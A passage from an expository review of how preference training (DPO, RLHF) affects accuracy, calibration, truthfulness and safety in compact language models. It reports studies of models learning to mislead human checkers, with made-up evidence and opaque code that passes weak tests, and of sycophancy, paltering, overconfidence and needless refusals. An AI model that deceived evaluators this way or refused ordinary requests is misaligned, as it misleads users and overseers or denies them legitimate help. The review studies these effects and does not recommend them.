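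Developers can also choose which preference pairs to train on. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, sorted pairs by how differently the starting model rated the two answers per token. DPO on the group with the smallest differences lowered general ability by 0.08 points, and the drop grew steadily to 0.84 points by the fourth group. Their explanation is that the model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly, while pairs it ranks very wrongly require large changes in its weights. Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length also tended to do more damage. Alignment gains were similar across the groups, so discarding the riskier pairs seems to sacrifice little alignment.

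### Whether the ability is lost or harder to reach

A lower score can mean that the model can no longer solve a problem, or that it still can but usually does something else. Better prompts or a vote over several answers can recover an ability the model still has, but if the ability is lost, the model needs to be retrained or have some of its old weights restored.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compared the internal effects of six preference methods on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using only the model's internal activity. The probes did worse on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B after DPO and ORPO. They did better after KTO and GRPO, and changed little after PPO and SimPO. Further analysis suggested that DPO had rotated features the model shared with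 its earlier version, while ORPO had weakened them.

These internal changes don't match the changes in the models' maths performance. After DPO, a judge model's maths rating rose from 8.25 to 8.60 out of 10 for Llama and from 8.45 to 8.85 for Qwen, even though the probes had become less accurate. After ORPO, the ratings fell to 2.75 and 6.55. The probes measure preferences, not arithmetic, and each rating rests on only about ten answers. The paper describes linear probing as a non-causal measure, meaning it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. A causal test would involve copying internal activity from the earlier checkpoint into the trained model and checking whether the right answers return.

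Sampling many answers to each question is a more direct test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that preference training cuts p, the chance that a single attempt is right, from 60% to 10%. A test that takes only the model's most likely answer will probably mark the problem wrong, but 32 attempts will include a right answer 97% of the time. If p falls to 0.1% instead, they will include one only 3% of the time. So if the gap between two checkpoints closes as the number of attempts k grows, this suggests that the ability has become harder to reach, whereas a gap that stays open suggests a real loss.

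*Sequent-Prover* (2026) applied this test to DPO, using pairs from formal reasoning tasks that a program had checked for correctness. A 4-billion-parameter model was right 85.6% of the time before DPO and 97.0% after. Before DPO, it could already solve 97.0% of the problems when given four attempts, so DPO mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. But many of the tasks offered only a few options, so some of the successes before DPO may have been lucky guesses.

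Reinforcement learning gives similar results in some models. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models' advantage on factual questions shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that training made known facts easier to recall instead of adding new ones. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the advantage also shrank for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but stayed large for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. That experiment stopped at 16 attempts, too few to show whether the larger models' advantage would eventually disappear.

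All three cases concern gains. Preference training can presumably also make a hidden ability harder to reach, but that needs separate evidence. The closest evidence is in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter model lost an average of 20.5 points during SFT and regained 10.2 during DPO, with improvements in every category. The paper attributes the original loss to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. About half the loss was recoverable without repeating the original training. The scores may understate the recovery because the DPO model wrote more before answering when told to return only a letter, which interfered with automatic scoring.

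Yuan's routing results suggest that both kinds of loss can occur in one run. Midway through training, 20% of the model's outputs were invented labels that looked like the real ones, such as one for total revenues in a particular quarter. By the end this had fallen to 11%, without any training on routing. The share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, from 15% early in training to 26%. Limiting the model to the five valid labels would prevent invented labels, but it wouldn't by itself stop the model from choosing the wrong one.

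The Llama-3 assistant whose score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% under DPO would be a good test case for multi-step maths. Sampling 64 solutions per problem from the checkpoints before and after DPO would show how much of that 19-point gap remains when the model gets many attempts. Scoring those solutions with a program that is lenient about formatting would separate format errors from wrong arithmetic.

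## Whether clearer answers are also more accurate

The Llama-3 assistant that lost 19 points on GSM8K after DPO also won far more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Answers can win more comparisons while their arithmetic gets worse because a preference label combines several judgements, including how readable an answer is, whether it does what the user asked, and whether it is right.

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence summary of a news report. A well-written, accurate five-sentence summary does not follow the instruction, while two smooth sentences with the wrong date follow it but are inaccurate.

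### What people gained from small RLHF models

Ouyang and colleagues collected some of these judgements separately. Their labellers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, then marked whether it attempted the right task, whether it met explicit constraints such as a length limit, and whether it made up information.

The labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way.

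The separate ratings suggest that part of this preference reflected real improvements. The PPO models attempted the right task and met constraints more often than GPT-3. On tasks that should draw only on the supplied text, such as summarising, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues had too few ratings to separate model sizes in their main comparison, so these results pool models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Keeping to a supplied text is also a different skill from solving a problem in several steps.

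Under their instructions, the labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The models were trained on the first standard and still did well by the second, so the two standards probably led to the same choices on most of the customers' prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that their largest model sometimes hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. They suspect the hedging arose partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They did not count how often it happened or report whether the smaller models did it too.

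### Truthfulness at each stage of training

Separate TruthfulQA results are available for the small model. The benchmark has 817 questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs, and Ouyang and colleagues graded the answers with models trained for that purpose. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. The table gives percentages for prompts that include a few example questions and answers.

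| Size | Measure | Base | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | True | 31.2 | 32.4 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 1.3B | True and informative | 19.3 | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6B | True | 22.0 | 43.6 | 58.6 | 47.6 |
| 6B | True and informative | 18.6 | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175B | True | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| 175B | True and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

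Mixing in pretraining text restored most of the lost benchmark scores but removed most of the smallest model's gain from PPO. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 28% of its improvement over the base model, compared with 72% for the 6-billion-parameter model and 87% for the largest.

The smallest model remained informative. Its share of true answers ended 1.5 points below the base model's, a difference within sampling error. The base model gave true but uninformative answers 12% of the time, compared with 1% for the model fine-tuned with pretraining text. That model may have lost truthfulness because web text repeats many of the false beliefs in the test. Ouyang and colleagues gave the pretraining text the same weight at every model size, and a small model may be less able to learn from that text without also learning its mistakes.

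PPO's improvement over the base model grew with model size, from 33 points to 39 and then 50. Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores more in larger models. Compact models therefore gained less on this test from preference training, even though the largest InstructGPT model lost the most on reading and translation.

Adding the pretraining text barely changed how often labellers preferred a model's answers, although it cut the smallest model's share of true and informative answers by 24 points. Two models with similar human ratings can therefore differ greatly in truthfulness. Labellers may rarely have seen the mistakes, because the customers' prompts probably included few questions built around false beliefs.

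A model can also score high on truthfulness by answering very little. When models were prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 93% of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model's answers were true, but only 19% were both true and informative.

### How a taste for style enters the reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward. The first is whether an answer is correct, which can take experts a long time to establish. The second is the rating a person gives in limited time. The third, which RLHF trains on, is the reward model's prediction of that rating, including the raters' biases. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were long or assertive, or agreed with the reader.

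The formulas for the reward model and for RLHF show how a mild habit can have a large effect. Suppose the reward depends on two things:

$$r(x,y)=a\,C(y)+b\,S(y)$$

Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 65% of the time when both sound equally confident, and a confident answer over a hedged one 70% of the time when both are equally correct. Let C be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if it sounds confident and 0 if it hedges. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a weight of a = log(65/35) = 0.62 on C and b = log(70/30) = 0.85 on S. With these weights, raters would choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 56% of the time, since σ(0.85 − 0.62) = 0.56, where σ is the logistic function.

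This is only a slight preference, but the best policy under the RLHF objective weights each answer by exp(r/β). With β at 0.1, training to that optimum would multiply the odds of the confident wrong answer over the hedged right one by about ten. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for agreement with the user, from preference data to a skewed reward to changed behaviour.

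An answer that is both right and confident still gets the highest reward, so training pushes a model towards that answer if it can solve the problem. If it can't, it can still get a higher reward by sounding sure. The bias towards confident answers may therefore do the most harm on questions beyond a model's ability, and there are more of these for a compact model.

The direction of the bias depends on the raters. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and that RLHF therefore produces models that assert things by default. The pumpkin answer shows the opposite error, after labellers were told to reward humility. Instructions can evidently change what the reward model favours, but they can also replace overconfidence with needless hedging.

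In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test called Marketplace, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so checking each statement for accuracy may not catch it.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

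Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to spot by training two 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then PPO. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it, and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

They used two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests, and because it matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other.

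They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which model had written each answer. Readers had three minutes and could refer to the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They measured the answers' accuracy with an answer key for the stories and a full set of tests for the programs.

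| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, after SFT (%) | Wrong answers approved, after PPO (%) | All verdicts wrong, after SFT (%) | All verdicts wrong, after PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The first two columns of results cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. PPO raised overall approval by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. People spent slightly longer on the PPO programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they didn't become careless.

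The two models misled people in different ways. After PPO, the story model's arguments for its wrong choices became more consistent, and it made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The other model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. People could not follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests, and the faulty programs often passed them all. A clear layout would have helped them find the errors. Readability can therefore support accuracy when someone checks the work, even though a readable answer is no more likely to be right.

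Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question how far the story results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they attribute much of the effect to faults in the training setup. The code cut the stories to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length, so the model's input usually lacked the passage it needed. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument. Because neither model could identify the right answer, the model being trained could improve its reward only by arguing better.

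They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as reward rose, so the new model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference.

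The original team replied that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater with no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, for which the length limit affected about 30% of problem descriptions. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although the model could earn its reward unusually easily.

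People in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, but the story results mainly show what happens when a model has no way to find the right answer. A compact model could be in the same position on a problem it can't solve. Wen and colleagues also found that training on whether answers were actually correct raised accuracy and misled people far less, which suggests that the reward is the source of the problem.

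### When a longer answer counts as more factual

Claims that a preference method improves accuracy depend on who or what judges it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. They ran SFT first, then trained with one of these methods on a mixture of general and safety preferences. They conclude that DPO and KTO perform best on factual accuracy.

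The judge for most tests was the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The factuality score is the share of answers it judged at least as good as the reference. It agreed with human experts on 78% of these comparisons. For summaries of online posts, a separate classifier checked for claims that the post did not support. Conciseness is the share of answers that the judge found no wordier than the reference. On prompts like those in the training data, all methods scored between 76% and 80% on factuality. The table shows results for less familiar prompts.

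| Training | Factuality, AlpacaEval (%) | Factuality, sequential instructions (%) | Conciseness, sequential instructions (%) | Factuality, summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.0 | 75.8 | 56.5 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 64.2 | 77.1 | 57.4 | 82.9 |
| DPO | 63.4 | 82.7 | 31.1 | 82.8 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 83.9 | 44.0 | 82.9 |
| PPO, one set of figures | 58.9 | 74.5 | 58.7 | 83.2 |
| PPO, another set | 65.7 | 84.2 | 18.0 | 83.2 |

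PPO has two rows because the paper reports two conflicting sets of results for it. In the second set, PPO matches DPO and KTO, which would contradict the claim that those two perform best.

DPO and KTO clearly beat SFT only on the sequential instructions, which are harder versions of the familiar prompts. On AlpacaEval, their leads of 1.4 and 3.8 points are within sampling error, assuming the scores are independent.

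Factuality and wordiness also rise together on the sequential instructions. The three sets of results with factuality above 80% have the three lowest conciseness scores, and both versions of the PPO results fit this pattern. Janiak and colleagues define factuality as accuracy *and completeness*, so a longer answer can score higher by covering more of the request without being right more often. On summaries, where the classifier checked only for unsupported claims, all methods scored within 0.4 points of each other. The summaries were also about equally concise, so the comparison can't show whether the scores were close because of the similar lengths or the choice of judge.

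These scores are weak evidence that DPO or KTO makes a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate. They are better evidence that these methods make the model answer more fully, which users may value. None of the scores measures multi-step reasoning separately.

### Training a small model to sound authoritative, flattering or persuasive

Changing the tone of the preferred answers tests the effect of style more directly. In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization*, a Stanford student project, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) ran SFT on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and then DPO on UltraFeedback. They also made three new versions of the preference data, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to write the preferred answers in an authoritative, sycophantic (flattering) or persuasive tone and leaving the rejected answers unchanged.

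The paper's headline figures are win rates, the share of the other models in the comparison that each model beats. The fall from 0.78 after SFT to 0.30 with the authoritative data suggests a large loss of accuracy, and the paper's discussion of related work treats a fall in this win rate as a 49% drop in accuracy for the sycophantic model. Test scores changed much less. In the table below, the average covers MMLU, HellaSwag and three question-answering tests, and the last column gives the share of 50 answers that a reward model preferred to the base model's.

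| Training | MMLU (%) | Average of five tests (%) | Preferred to base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.2 | 48.6 | – |
| SFT | 47.8 | 51.4 | 82 |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 47.6 | 49.4 | 82 |
| SFT, then DPO, authoritative | 46.0 | 48.8 | 54 |
| SFT, then DPO, sycophantic | 46.9 | 49.0 | 26 |
| SFT, then DPO, persuasive | 47.0 | 51.2 | 40 |

DPO from the SFT checkpoint lowered average accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The persuasive model kept nearly all its test accuracy, yet the reward model scored its answers higher than the base model's less than half the time. With UltraFeedback, average accuracy fell by 2 points but the preference rate stayed the same. In both cases, a preference score would have predicted accuracy poorly.

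The sycophantic model shows that the three qualities of an answer don't always occur together. Asked how to apply a function to every item in a Python list, it correctly named the map function but surrounded it with praise for the question. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to 200 prompts and gave this model the lowest ratings for helpfulness, relevance and factuality. The test scores suggest that the model retained about as much knowledge as before but had been trained to answer less usefully.

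The new versions also used different training settings from ordinary UltraFeedback, including a β of 0.0075 instead of 0.1 and a limit of 100 steps, so the three tones can be compared more fairly with each other than with the UltraFeedback model. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira say their flattery was too extreme to represent subtler kinds. A reward model may give constant praise a low score and still give a high score to an answer that goes along with a user's mistake.

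### How preference training can make a model overconfident

A model can become overconfident even if its reward depends only on correctness. Suppose it faces many questions on which option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and it can't tell which are which. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 60%. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling answers at those rates earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A upwards. The KL penalty limits the change, and under the best policy the odds become

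$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{0.6-0.4}{\beta}\Big)$$

With β at 0.1, the odds are 11 to 1, so the model gives A a probability of 92%. A is still the most likely answer and still right 60% of the time, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test has not changed, but confidence now exceeds accuracy by 32 percentage points. Hu and colleagues measured a similar pattern in published compact models. Accuracy barely changed while calibration error rose sharply, though their comparison covered all of post-training, not just preference tuning.

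Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira measured the change in calibration from the SFT checkpoint, which isolates the effect of the preference stage. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's calibration error on all five tests. On MMLU the error grew from 0.149 to 0.192, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Calibration error doesn't show whether a model is too confident or too cautious, so the result is consistent with the explanation above but doesn't prove it.

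The style of the data affected calibration less predictably. All three altered datasets also raised calibration error on MMLU and HellaSwag, but they lowered it on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 0.240 to between 0.093 and 0.146. Averaged over the five tests, the persuasive model was better calibrated than the SFT model, with an error of 0.124 compared with 0.149, even though it wrote phrases such as "Trust me on this" without giving evidence. A model's wording can therefore express a quite different level of confidence from its internal probabilities, so developers who want either to be reliable have to test it separately.

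Some of the added certainty can come from SFT. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their models divided probability between two versions of a sentence that differed in the social group mentioned. They used entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, entropy was 0.448 before fine-tuning, 0.356 after SFT and 0.355 after PPO, which means the PPO model was about as certain as the SFT model. Neither version is the right answer, so the test measures certainty but not accuracy.

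Another indirect measure of overconfidence is how much a model's output changes with the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly it chooses among likely tokens. An overconfident model should change little, because it gives the alternatives hardly any probability. When Janiak and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, the SFT model's factuality on summaries fell by 7 points, but the DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO models' scores fell by only 2 to 3. This suggests that preference training had concentrated their probabilities on fewer tokens. On the sequential instructions, however, the SFT model's score did not fall either, so the effect may be specific to summaries.

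## What safety training gains and costs in small models

Developers train models on preferences partly to make them safer, so they have to weigh any loss of accuracy against the gain in safety. Two experiments on compact models measured that gain separately for SFT and DPO, and DPO after SFT did not make the model measurably safer in either one.

In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter Meta model, on the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues. A separate reward model then scored the answers to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary requests. Answers to harmful requests counted as harmless if they scored at least −3, and answers to ordinary requests counted as helpful if they scored above −2.

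| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 |
| DPO | 36 | 46 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 |

Pant concludes that SFT followed by DPO did best on every measure, but the model trained with SFT alone gave harmless answers more often. With 50 prompts, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 10 points, so all the differences in harmlessness could be chance. SFT's 34-point gain in helpfulness is clear, but the further 10 points from DPO could also be chance. DPO also involved less training, with one pass using LoRA compared with two full passes for SFT.

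The reward model is a poor measure of harm. Pant found that it gave very low scores to the untrained model's empty or irrelevant replies, which would put these replies below the threshold for harmlessness, even though an empty reply harms nobody. Part of the apparent gain from SFT may therefore come from the model learning to write proper sentences.

An experiment in Hausa, a West African language the model can barely use, had a similar problem. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to handle harmful requests in the language. They ran SFT on either 3,000 human-corrected examples or those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations, then ran DPO from each SFT checkpoint. Google's Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The last two columns of the table are ratings out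 of 100.

| Training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Language quality on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| DPO after the first | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DPO after the second | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

The judge classified every version, including the untrained model, as refusing all 500 harmful requests. The refusal rate alone would make the untrained model look perfectly safe, but it mostly failed to write coherent Hausa. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, it described the shop.

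SFT taught the model to refuse in fluent Hausa, but also to refuse many harmless requests. DPO cut needless refusals to 11% but removed nearly all the fluency. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when, but DPO may simply have undone the SFT, since both DPO versions are within about 2 points of the untrained model on all three measures. The sample answers also support this explanation. When asked what dahu is (a millet dish), both DPO versions replied in Chinese, as the untrained model had.

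The helpfulness ratings also need caution, because the judge rated a fluent but wrong answer as helpful. One SFT version had replied that dahu was an organisation that looks after animals.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Needless refusals come partly from a conflict in the preference data. Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one, which became the rejected answer in training. A reply such as "I can't answer that" may be the best available when someone is trying to provoke harm but the worst when someone is asking for help. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, where they usually scored the rejected answer higher.

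A reward model trained on both sets has to recognise what kind of request it is reading before it can judge the answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger reward models do this better, because they separate reasonable requests from harmful ones more reliably. They tested this by changing the weight λ on the harmlessness loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

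Raising λ, the weight on harmlessness, from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy far more in the smallest reward model than in the largest. Small reward models were also more sensitive to the mix of data when the total was fixed at 42,000 comparisons. If a reward model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a heavier weight on harmlessness makes it favour cautious answers to both.

Developers can avoid this weakness by training a compact language model against a larger reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did. But the language model still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when it answers.

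Even large models can learn to be too cautious. Early in Bai and colleagues' project, many of their RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers think the models had trained too much on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and gets a high harmlessness reward, while a useful answer takes more skill. The harmlessness data also gave the models examples of what to avoid but not of good replies, because people had only picked the worse of two answers. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

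Pant trained on the same data and noticed that in many pairs, both answers seemed about equally harmful. A model trained with DPO would learn little about safety from such pairs.

### The safety tax in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model

The largest reported losses from safety training come from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three models with 32 billion parameters each, four times the upper limit for a compact model. They fine-tuned every weight for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, using either the DirectRefusal or the SafeChain dataset. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain gives the model long reasoning to imitate before the reply.

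The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic classifier. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
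| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's accuracy but also made it much more likely to answer harmful requests. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset then almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain dataset instead halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7 points.

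Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but results from their other two models don't fully support this. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA under SafeChain, but this was not a trade-off because its share of harmful answers also rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The 8-point drop could also be due to chance, since GPQA here has only 198 questions.

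This experiment used SFT on safety data rather than preference training, so it shows how much such data can damage a reasoning model, but not what RLHF or DPO does. The training examples also included only harmful requests, so none of them reinforced problem solving.

### The same recipe at 7 billion parameters

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe on the compact s1.1-7B, with the same learning rate and number of passes. They added two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, and tested a remedy that rewrites the examples. The average covers GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and the last column averages three safety tests.

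| Safety examples | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of four (%) | Safe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 81.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.6 | 10.2 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 71.1 | 65.6 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 66.3 | 54.3 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 69.7 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 35.2 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 60.0 | 59.0 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

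With DirectRefusal, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 71 points on MATH-500, compared with 43 for the 32-billion-parameter model. That fits the capacity argument, but two models tested by different teams are weak evidence for an effect of size. On GPQA, the smaller model lost less, 14 points against 23, but its final score of 25.8% is about what guessing among four options would achieve, so it had little room to fall further.

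Xie and colleagues blame the difference between the safety examples, which other models or people wrote, and the text that the model in training would write itself. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Ask the model to put each example's reasoning and reply into its own words.
2. Reject any rewriting that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and keep the original text in its place.
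3. Run ordinary SFT on the result.

Rewriting the training examples to match the model's own style more closely recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal and 21 of the 37 lost with R1-ACT, but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1. In further tests, reasoning scores fell as more of the original examples were added and rose with the share of rewritten ones. But the rewriting also replaced DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied text, so the closer match in style may not be the only reason it worked. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that much of the damaging training was unnecessary.

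The scores may partly reflect answer format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 19.2% on MATH-500 in these tests, but Hu and colleagues measured 49% for the same model on only the hardest MATH problems.

### Changing fewer weights

LoRA limits the damage differently, by restricting how the weights can change. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) kept the DirectRefusal examples and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It found that full fine-tuning of the largest model spread its changes over roughly 40 to 100 directions in most layers. Earlier research suggests that one or a few directions control refusal, so most of those changes may be unnecessary.

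Xue and Mirzasoleiman used LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible. After up to ten passes through the training data, the models were about as safe as after full fine-tuning and reasoned almost as well as before safety training. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on the reasoning tests. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on AIME, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on coding. They plot these results without listing the scores, so the exact size of the losses is unclear.

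They explain the result with a simplified linear model that has one old skill to preserve and one safety task to learn. If r is the LoRA rank, r_s the rank the safety task needs and D a measure of how many directions the old skill is spread over, the loss on the old skill is at most about

$$L_{\text{old}}\approx C\,\frac{r-r_s}{D}$$

C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the skill completely. The formula assumes that r is at least r_s and that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the input. If r is 8 and r_s is 1, the bound is 6% of C when D is 118.5 and 45% when D is 15.5. When D is 1.2, the bound is greater than C and so gives no protection. Full fine-tuning in this model erases the skill completely, because the skill depends on directions that carry only noise in the safety data, and training drives the weights on those directions to zero.

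The theory predicts that LoRA protects complex skills such as reasoning better than simple ones. To check this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same kind of safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and tested it on three short language-understanding tasks. LoRA did not balance safety and accuracy well. This agrees with the theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others, which could explain the result. This result is the more relevant one for developers of ordinary compact assistants. LoRA doesn't prevent needless refusals either. Lemofouet and colleagues used it throughout, and needless refusals still rose to 40.5% after SFT.

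### Reinforcement learning for safety

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) replaced SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on preferences scores the model's own answers. This is the closest of the remedies to RLHF. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and compared it with SFT on three safety datasets and with contrastive pivot optimization, which learns from pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. In the table, the reasoning score is the average of GPQA, MATH-500 and two years of AIME, and the safety score is the share of risky requests in AIR-Bench that the model refused.

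| Training | 7B, reasoning (%) | 7B, safety (%) | 8B, reasoning (%) | 8B, safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 26 | 67.7 | 40 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 59 | 68.1 | 51 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 | 25 | 64.7 | 29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 41 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Preference pairs, R2D-R1 | 52.0 | 41 | 64.9 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 55.9 | 66 | 68.5 | 58 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best averages on both models. But SFT on STAR-1 also preserved reasoning, so Jia and colleagues' broader claim that SFT damages reasoning is supported mainly by the other two datasets. The choice of dataset changed the SFT results by up to 8 points, far more than the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts.

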